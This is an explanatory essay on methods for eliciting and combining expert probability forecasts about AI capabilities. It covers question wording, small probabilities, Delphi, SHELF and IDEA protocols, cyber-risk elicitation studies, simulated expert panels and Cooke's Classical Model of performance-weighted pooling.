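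But a test result is narrower than what decision-makers want to know, so someone also has to estimate how likely the real capability is given each result. Suppose an insider gives a 30% chance that the model will pass, a 70% chance that it has the capability if it passes, and a 10% chance that it has the capability even if it fails. The overall probability that it has the capability is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%. An analyst can score the 30% in April. The other two numbers are judgements about how good the test is, and they may have to come from different people, because an engineer who can predict the score on a biology test may not know what that score implies about making a weapon.

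### How wording moves answers

People can give very different answers to two questions that seem to be about the same thing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and that forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

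The 69-year gap is strange, because occupations seem to consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or be close to it. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the result wasn't a fluke.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have taken "fully automatable" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

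The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when researchers named the years by which they would give 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is a fair summary of what the researchers said, but a company deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know why the answers differ. With sixteen insiders, giving each wording to a random half would detect only a very large effect of wording. It would be more useful to ask everyone both versions, some days apart, and talk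 to those whose answers change.

Even when respondents understand a question, the people reporting the results can misstate what the answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say that the "rapid" scenario best matched reality, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries corrected wording. The two quantities can differ greatly. For example, if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 50% would choose a slower scenario, they would give "rapid" no chance of being the most common choice.

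### Asking for small probabilities

A form whose lowest option is "under 50%" cannot record the difference between 0.1% and 3%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's staff survey. If a form has to offer ranges, they should become narrower towards zero, such as under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 3%, and 3% to 10%. A blank space that accepts decimals is simpler. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. When Mosteller and Youtz collected numerical readings of "possible" in 1990, the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

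The way a question asks for a small probability can change the answer enormously. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, participants saw a list of events with known odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and were asked to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

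AI Impacts doubts that experts who say 5% really believe the probability is tiny. Someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. AI researchers who had thought hard about the subject also gave probabilities similar to, or somewhat higher than, those given by researchers who hadn't. AI Impacts knows of no other case where such an extreme effect has been observed, and the lower answers may not be more accurate. The follow-up introduced the odds format and the comparison events together, so we can't tell which of them changed the answers.

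Preston and Baratta found in 1948 that people treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high ones as lower. Professors of mathematics and statistics did the same, so mathematical training may do little to prevent this error.

Comparison events are still useful if they cover the whole range of probabilities and respondents use them to check an answer they have already given. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests both comparative judgements and the "1 in X" format. An insider who has written 0.1% can ask whether the capability is about as unlikely as ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024) or closer to a double six (1 in 36). Another option is to ask for a frequency, such as "Of 1,000 models with test results like these, how many could do this?" This makes 0.3% as easy to write as 3%, since the answers are 3 and 30. If an insider's answers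 in two formats differ by a factor of ten, neither is ready to be used in a safety decision.

### Breaking a question into steps

Insiders may find it easier to judge the parts of a difficult question than the whole. If an outcome requires A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) means the probability of B if A happens.

Suppose that automating a research project requires a model to write the code, choose worthwhile experiments and notice its own mistakes. An insider thinks there is a 40% chance that the next model will be a big improvement. If it is, the model has a 90% chance of doing each of these things, and if not, a 20% chance. The probability of each is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. Multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 0.48^3, or 11%.

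That is much too low. If the model can write the code, it is probably the big improvement, so it is more likely to have the other skills too. The chance that it has all three is 0.4 × 0.9^3 + 0.6 × 0.2^3, or 30%. The same insider would also get 30% by multiplying the chances for each step in order: 48% for writing the code, 72.5% for choosing experiments if it can write the code, and 85% for noticing mistakes if it can do both. Each question therefore has to begin "Suppose the model has managed everything so far".

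Decomposition can mislead in other ways. Someone who divides a problem into eight steps and gives each a cautious-sounding 70% ends up with an overall probability below 6%, but might have given a higher number if asked directly. The steps also describe only one route to the outcome. If a model could speed up research enormously without choosing experiments well, perhaps by running all of them, the analyst has to add the probability of that route. It helps to ask for the overall probability too and discuss any large difference between it and the product of the steps.

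Conditional questions can also show which evidence to look for. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters with excellent records estimated how much each possible answer would change their own estimates. Each question's score was the expected change, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scored low. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

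### Changing the time window

Insiders may have given a probability for the next year when a company needs one for the next quarter. Dividing by four is nearly right for small probabilities but fails for large ones. If the capability is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the conversion is

p_short = 1 − (1 − p_long)^(short/long).

If a capability has a 20% chance of arriving within twelve months, it has an 80% chance of not arriving in that time. Assuming the chance is the same in each quarter, the probability that a quarter passes without the capability arriving is 0.8^(1/4), or 94.6%, which leaves a 5.4% chance of arrival within three months. By the same formula, a 90% chance in twelve months becomes 44% in three months, while dividing by four gives only 22.5%.

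A constant rate is a strong assumption, and a poor one when progress is accelerating. If the rate instead doubles every quarter, the four quarters carry weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first quarter then has one-fifteenth of the total weight, so a 20% probability for the year implies 1 − 0.8^(1/15), or 1.5%, for that quarter. Converting from a short window to a long one can produce a larger error. An insider who gives 5.4% for the next three months and expects the rate to keep doubling every quarter should give 57% for the year, but the constant-rate formula would give 20%.

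The formula also assumes that the capability doesn't exist yet. If 8 of the 20 percentage points stand for the chance that a model already has it, the three-month figure is about 11%, even with a constant rate for the other 12 points. Capabilities also often arrive with new models, so if the next model finishes training in May, the capability may be unlikely to appear before then.

It is better to ask about three, six and twelve months directly and use the formula to check the answers. The check is necessary because ordinary forecasters give about the same probability for a six-month window as for a twelve-month one, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. An insider who says 20% for both is implying that the event has no chance of first happening in the second half of the year.

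### A complete question about research automation

An executive might ask staff, "How likely is it that AI will automate AI research soon?" One way to make this question checkable is to use a scale that Pistillo and colleagues describe, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI leads", AI agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Asking when the share will pass 50% would take little effort, but the company would be classifying its own work, and people would still be supervising the AI agents.

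*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more direct measure that compares how people, AI systems and mixed teams perform on research tasks. Even if AI working alone beats people working alone, people may still add something useful to a mixed team, so comparing AI with researchers who use AI comes closer to what the executive wants to know. The version below uses real projects the company already plans to do, which keeps the cost down. It covers only projects of about two weeks, so it would not show whether AI could plan a year of research.

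> What is the probability that AI agents working alone will do at least as well as researchers using AI on 20 or more of 40 AI research projects at this company between 1 January and 31 March 2027?

The fine print would read:

- The agents may use any model that the company has trained by 1 January 2027, whether or not it has released the model.
- An outside evaluator draws the 40 projects at random from those that research teams have planned but not started and expect to take one experienced researcher about two weeks.
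- One researcher and one group of agents carry out each project separately, with the same computing budget for experiments.
- The agents have the company's best internal tools and up to one billion tokens per project. They receive a written brief and no human help or feedback after that.
- Three researchers from other teams compare the results without knowing who produced them. The agents succeed on a project if at least two of the three rate their result as equal or better. Agents that miss the deadline of 31 March fail that project.
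- The evaluator, who owns no shares in the company, announces the answer by 30 April 2027. If the rules don't cover a case, the evaluator decides it by asking whether people still improved the research.
- If the evaluator cannot complete the comparison, the question is void. Respondents separately state the probability that this will happen.
- Respondents give each probability as a percentage, with decimals if needed, and again as "1 in X".

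## Group procedures: Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

A company could send a question like that one to its staff and average the replies. If five insiders answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is about 19%. Stopping there would be a mistake, because the person who said 60% may have misread the question, or may have seen a model in training do something the others haven't heard about yet.

A discussion among the five would probably settle which it was, but a senior or very confident person can dominate. People also anchor on the first number they hear, adjusting too little from it, and a group that reaches agreement can easily become overconfident. Delphi, SHELF and IDEA are procedures for sharing what people know while limiting these problems.

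### Delphi

The research institute RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. Experts receive a briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary, including the reasoning behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Three rounds typically take three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

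Delphi traditionally produces a consensus, but there is no settled definition of consensus. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports definitions ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi avoids the problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the experts' answers.

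Anonymity protects against one person dominating the group, since a junior engineer can't defer to the head of research without knowing which estimate that person gave. Private first estimates also prevent people from anchoring on a colleague's answer, at least until they see the summary.

Delphi can improve accuracy, but Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, caution that answers may converge without getting closer to the truth. For example, an insider who said 60% might learn that the median is 10%, worry about having been rash, and move to 15%. The group would then agree more, but it may have lost its best information. Improvement seems to depend on experts sharing their reasons as well as their numbers. Even then, experts who communicate only through a facilitator's summaries may not notice that they have understood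 the question differently.

### SHELF

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, each expert starts by working out a probability distribution individually with a facilitator. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) teaches several ways to do this. In the roulette method, the expert spreads chips over the possible values. For example, an insider might use 20 chips, each worth 5%, to forecast how many of 40 research projects AI agents will do as well as researchers. Placing seven chips on "20 or more" means the insider gives a 35% probability that the agents will match researchers on at least half the projects.

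The facilitator then shows the group everyone's distributions and asks people to explain the differences. Finally, the group agrees on the single distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to give up their own view, so the insider who said 60% can still believe it while accepting that an observer who had heard all five might say 25%.

A good facilitator keeps the loudest person from taking over. Experts give their upper and lower limits before any middle value, to reduce anchoring. The imaginary observer mainly guards against overconfidence, because such a person would take the experts' disagreement seriously and keep the distribution wide. Soares and colleagues warn that the procedure needs an experienced facilitator, and that consensus methods can otherwise produce artificially narrow distributions.

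There is little direct evidence on whether SHELF's answers are more accurate than a simple average. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) used proper scoring rules to compare SHELF with equal weighting and with the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. But it covered only one elicitation, for one clinical trial, which is too little to rank the methods.

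### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts look into the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers without names attached, and discuss the evidence and what the question means. Finally, they answer again in private, and the analyst combines the second answers with a formula. As in SHELF, the experts talk to each other directly, but they don't have to agree, and no one learns who gave which final number.

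When the answer is a quantity, such as the number of months until a model passes a certain test, each expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first keeps people from anchoring on their best guess. The fourth question asks how sure people are of the range they chose, because this makes them less overconfident than asking them for a 90% range.

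The drawback is that one expert's range may represent 60% confidence and another's 95%, so the analyst has to rescale them before comparing them. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, converted every range to 80%. With L, B and U for the lowest value, best guess and highest value, and c for the stated confidence in per cent, the new limits are

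L₈₀ = B − (B − L) × 80/c

U₈₀ = B + (U − B) × 80/c.

Suppose an insider gives a range of 5 to 14 months, with a best guess of 8 and 60% confidence. The distance from the best guess to each end grows by a factor of 80/60, so the range becomes 4 to 16 months. If the formula produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of months, the analyst cuts the range off at the limit.

This straight-line rule is crude. If someone's beliefs follow a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence should widen their range by 52%, but the rule widens it by only 33%. Hemming and colleagues found that more complex methods made little difference to the charts that participants discussed, and they told participants to change any rescaled range that didn't match their beliefs. An analyst who uses the rescaled limits in a risk calculation without that check may get ranges that are too narrow.

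For the probability of a one-off event, experts give only a lowest, highest and best guess. It isn't clear what it means for a probability of 10% to "really" lie between 5% and 20%, a criticism Hanea and colleagues accept. They ask for the lowest and highest guesses mainly because doing so makes experts think harder about their best guess.

### Does the discussion help?

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on fourteen questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would become known within months. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and the researchers assigned them at random to eight groups. Fifty-eight stayed for the second round. The exercise took about five weeks and was entirely remote. The groups' averages were almost always better than individuals' answers, and second answers were generally better than first ones.

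Some of the gain came from catching mistakes. In one question, participants estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count per two-minute tow. One participant who had written 60 changed it to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, that slip would have raised the average by about 6.

Hanea and colleagues report similar results from a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which 150 people used IDEA on 155 questions about world events. Most participants' Brier scores improved after discussion. Those who posted more comments and evidence also scored better, though they may just have been more motivated.

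Neither study had a control group that answered twice without discussion. Some people would improve just by thinking about a question again, so we don't know how much of the gain came from discussion. Participants in the tournament also became more confident after the discussion, and Hanea and colleagues suspect this came more from seeing other people's ranges than from the arguments.

### Cybersecurity experts and the hardest solvable task

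Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to connect a model's test results to a real-world danger. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five challenges with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest challenge a model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They gave the experts a starting point of 25%, which was professional forecasters' earlier estimate of the chance without AI.

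Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two couldn't attend and two left halfway through the two-hour online workshop, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The remaining experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than hacking challenges, which are neat, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

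The published estimates for a challenge that took the fastest humans about four hours show what discussion did:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Estimates converged within each group, even as the groups moved further apart. If Murray and colleagues had run only Group A, they would have seen three experts nearly agree on a figure just under 60% and would not have known that equally qualified people could settle on 33%. Five people are too few to support general conclusions about discussion, but the result is a good reason to run at least two groups and compare them.

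Murray and colleagues list the small sample and the short time for deliberation as limitations. For each challenge, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They also saw the challenges in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to give a higher number each time. The question was also unclear, because "can solve" could mean once or every time. A later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), specifies that the model solves the challenge more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder.

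### Nine risk models

In December 2025, the same research organisation, SaferAI, extended the approach to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

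Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They answered IDEA's four questions on their own time, met online for a discussion led by forecasters with excellent records, and then answered again. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to produce 50 sets of answers per round. A single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

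The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. This measures consistency with the group rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could be far from the truth. It is also a fair test only if everyone has the same information. An insider who has seen a decisive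 result should give a best guess far from the group's average and a narrow range.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They didn't model how defenders would respond, and no data directly link a benchmark score to an increase in real attacks.

For the other eight scenarios, simulated experts supplied the estimates. In two of them, the expected damage fell when attackers gained AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The models turn a lowest value a, a best guess m and a highest value b into an average with the formula (a + 4m + b)/6, so overconfidence about the range can make a risk look smaller. If the damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, the average is $5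 million. If the range narrows to between $1 million and $3 million, the average drops to $2 million, although the best guess hasn't changed.

### Panels simulated by language models

The simulated experts were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different cybersecurity professional to imitate. On the ransomware scenario, where Murray and colleagues could compare them with people, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its quantities together, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure.

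Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels of five personas each. The true probability that an attack succeeds is unknown, so they checked the method against known benchmark scores. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the personas to estimate it, in a single round, from the other agents' scores. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

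The panels' accuracy also depended on what they knew about the agents, as a human expert's would. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between the panels' estimates and true scores on Cybench fell from about 0.97 to −0.22.

The personas were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell inside a persona's plausible range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Five personas also did not provide five independent opinions. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with a second round, in which the personas revised their estimates after reading a simulated mediator's summary. Personas based on the same language model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points in the second. Changing the language model affected the estimates more than changing the persona. A narrow spread within such a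 panel is therefore not a reason to be confident in its estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran the 2025 Cybench study with simulated experts. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of Group A on average, but the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. If Group B was right, GPT-5.1 and Group A were both wrong. SaferAI's own simulated experts had matched the more cautious humans in earlier experiments, so each simulated panel agreed with some human experts, but on opposite sides.

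Agreement is also weak evidence because language models learn from the same reports and papers that experts read, so they can pick up the same mistakes. Human experts who independently reach the same number may have the same problem, though their different careers give them some experience they don't share.

A better use for simulated panels may be to find faults in a question before busy people see it. A company could run such a check in an afternoon. In the rerun of the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave oddly low figures for ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that most of them had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was about the $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

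Insiders are worth asking because they have seen things that aren't in any public model's training data, so a simulated panel can't replace them. The company could put confidential results into the briefing and run the panel on its own computers. But it would then be using its own model to judge how dangerous its next model is, and someone would have to show that the answers were honest.

### What changes when the panellists are insiders

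Unlike most participants in these studies, insiders have a boss in the room, and some may be discussing whether to delay a product that their manager has spent a year on. People in many companies also want status or have reasons to guard information, and Hanea and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their results hold in groups with such members.

IDEA seems the best fit of the three procedures. Written Delphi rounds are slow and make misunderstandings hard to spot, and SHELF would require staff and managers to agree on one answer in front of each other. IDEA would also have helped with Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6. All sixteen respondents, not only the five who gave worrying answers, would have discussed what the threshold meant and then answered again in private.

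Anonymity is harder to maintain among colleagues. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends removing names from the first-round charts so that seniority and reputation don't sway people. In a team of ten, though, a comment about a particular experiment can identify its author, so the facilitator should paraphrase the written reasons. Putting managers in a different group from the people who report to them would also help. Murray and colleagues similarly split up participants from the same organisation in the Cybench study. The facilitator should come from outside the chain of command and be the only person who can link names to estimates.

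Confidential evidence is harder to handle because the insiders who have seen it can't explain their estimates to the others, and the others can't challenge them. Suppose only two of ten insiders are allowed to know about a training result, and those two average 50% while the other eight average 10%. The overall average of 18% hides the fact that the two who have seen the result are far more worried. The company could restrict the panel to people with the same access. Otherwise, the facilitator should record what each person has seen and report the two groups' averages separately. Either way, the facilitator needs access to everything the panel discusses. An outside evaluator could fill this role under a confidentiality agreement.

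Then there is the deadline. A release decision may be a week away, while the Great Barrier Reef study took five weeks and a Delphi study takes months. Much of that time goes on waiting for people to reply, and an employer can simply clear their calendars. With four or five questions, a company could fit IDEA into a working week:

- On Monday, the facilitator goes through the questions and evidence with everyone, and the panel practises on a question with a known answer.
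- On Tuesday, everyone investigates and submits private estimates with reasons.
- On Wednesday, the facilitator circulates the anonymous answers, and two or more groups discuss them separately.
- On Thursday, everyone submits a second private estimate.
- On Friday, the analyst combines the answers and reports them together with the individual estimates, the differences between groups and any changes since Tuesday.

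Soares and colleagues suggest that a British health-research protocol may suit urgent decisions, when even a week is too long. Experts answer individually, without discussion, and the analyst gives their answers equal weight. This also removes pressure from colleagues, but nobody catches mistakes such as writing 60 instead of 0.6. The facilitator should at least go through the question with everyone before they answer, and ask anyone with an extremely high or low estimate to check it.

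## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Insiders may still give very different final answers after a week of discussion, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each person. Their respect for one another may be a poor guide. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which peer rankings matched the experts' experience and publication records but not their performance. Weights based on scientific citations have also produced pooled estimates with "unacceptably low" accuracy.

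In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s, experts answer seed questions with known answers as well as the target questions. The analyst then weights each expert's target answers by performance on the seed questions rather than by reputation. Analysts have used the method with more than a hundred panels, including one that advised on the long eruption at Montserrat. The name comes from classical statistics, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data.

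### From three percentiles to a probability

For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose the question is what percentage a model will score on a biology test, and an expert answers 30, 45 and 75. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance the score will be below 30, a 50% chance it will be below 45, and a 5% chance it will be above 75. The three numbers divide the possible scores into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

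The analyst spreads the probability evenly within each interval. If a score above 60 would trigger stronger safeguards, this expert's probability of that is

0.05 + 0.45 × (75 − 60)/(75 − 45) = 27.5%.

A question about a quantity can therefore give the probability of crossing a threshold, even though nobody asked for that probability directly.

### The calibration score

Over many seeds, about 5% of the true answers should fall below a calibrated expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, and so on. The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from that pattern. It is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

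calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)).

N is the number of seeds, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The quantity on the right roughly follows this distribution when the observed and expected shares differ only by chance. This quantity is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they diverge. An interval with no answers adds nothing to the sum.

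Suppose three insiders, Ana, Ben and Carol, each answer ten seed questions. For Ben, the quantity is 20 × (0.4 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.45)), or 6.22.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N·Σ s ln(s/p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| Carol | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

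A calibrated expert would do as badly as Ben about one time in ten, so Ben may just have been unlucky. Carol's ranges missed eight out of ten true answers, and a calibrated expert would miss that many about five times in a million.

Small differences between scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two experts who gave identical ranges for ten seeds. One scored 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds. The other got four medians exactly right but scored 0.39, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good. They show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seeds.

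### Information and weights

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the answers are. For each question, the information score is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the whole range of possible values that interval i takes up. For percentages, the whole range can be 0 to 100. Otherwise it runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, or to the true answer if that lies further out, plus 10% at each end. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

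If Ana answers 30, 50 and 70 to a question about a percentage, her information score is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2), or 0.55. Ben's 40, 50 and 60 earns 1.15, and Carol's 45, 50 and 55 earns 1.76. (The score measures more than width. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also earn 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.)

The analyst averages each expert's information scores over all the seeds, multiplies the average by the calibration score, and makes the weights proportional to the products. If the three insiders' ranges always had the widths above, the results would be:

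| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Ben | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 28% |
| Carol | 0.000005 | 1.76 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |

Carol's narrow ranges can't make up for her poor calibration, because information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude.

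Now suppose the target is the biology test. Ana gives the 30, 45 and 75 from before, so her probability of a score above 60 is 27.5%. Ben gives 40, 50 and 65, which implies 20%, and Carol gives 65, 70 and 75, which implies 95%. With performance weights the pooled probability is 25%, and with equal weights it is 48%. (These figures average the experts' probabilities. Averaging their percentiles is a different operation and tends to produce overconfident pools.)

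The method also gives a weight of zero to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. With the cut-off, the weights act as a proper scoring rule in the long run. To choose it, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, pools everyone at or above that score, and scores the pool on the seeds as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product. Here the options are to use all three experts, Ana and Ben, or Ana alone.

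One expert often ends up with all the weight. Colson and Cooke found this in 13 of 33 studies that recalculated weights for each question. The other experts' answers usually had some value, but adding them to the best expert's didn't improve the pool. Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their answers help set the range of possible values. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and Nane re-examined, removing one zero-weight expert from the panel lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

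A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes shows how much qualified people can differ in calibration. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions about figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million, and the expert with the lowest score gave the most informative answers on the target questions. Two experts received all the weight, and their pool scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight pool of all nine. The two pools gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

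### How experts and pools have scored

In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, which date from 2006 to March 2015, only 87 of the 320 experts passed the calibration test by scoring above 0.05. About a third scored less than 0.0001. If all the experts had been calibrated, only about one in twenty would have failed. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and about three-quarters of the experts failed. Even so, about four in five panels in the 33 earlier studies had at least one expert who passed, and about two-thirds had two or more.

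Judging performance weights on the same seeds that determined them would be circular. The ideal test would use the target questions, but analysts rarely learn their answers. Cooke and colleagues instead calculated the weights from 80% of the seeds in each study and tested the pool on the remaining 20%. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose the two left out, and they averaged the results over all 45.

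Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights winning at least 42 times would be about one in five million.

The comparison scored each method by multiplying calibration by information, and performance weights came out ahead on information. On the held-out seed questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both scores are respectable. Performance weights mainly give a company a narrower range, with slightly worse calibration. This is useful if the equal-weight range is too wide to support any decision, but less so if the company's main worry is being surprised by something outside the range.

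The gain from performance weights also depends on how well calibrated the best expert is. When that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on the held-out seed questions. Otherwise, they scored only 1.2 times as high. The number of experts made less difference.

For single best estimates, weighting experts matters less than asking them for ranges. Cooke and colleagues compared the median of each pool with a plain average of the experts' medians. The plain average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weight pool, so performance weights reduced the equal-weight pool's error by only about 12%.

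### Whether good performance persists

Weighting experts by their scores makes sense only if the scores reflect skill. An expert might instead do well because they were rested or the seed questions happened to suit them.

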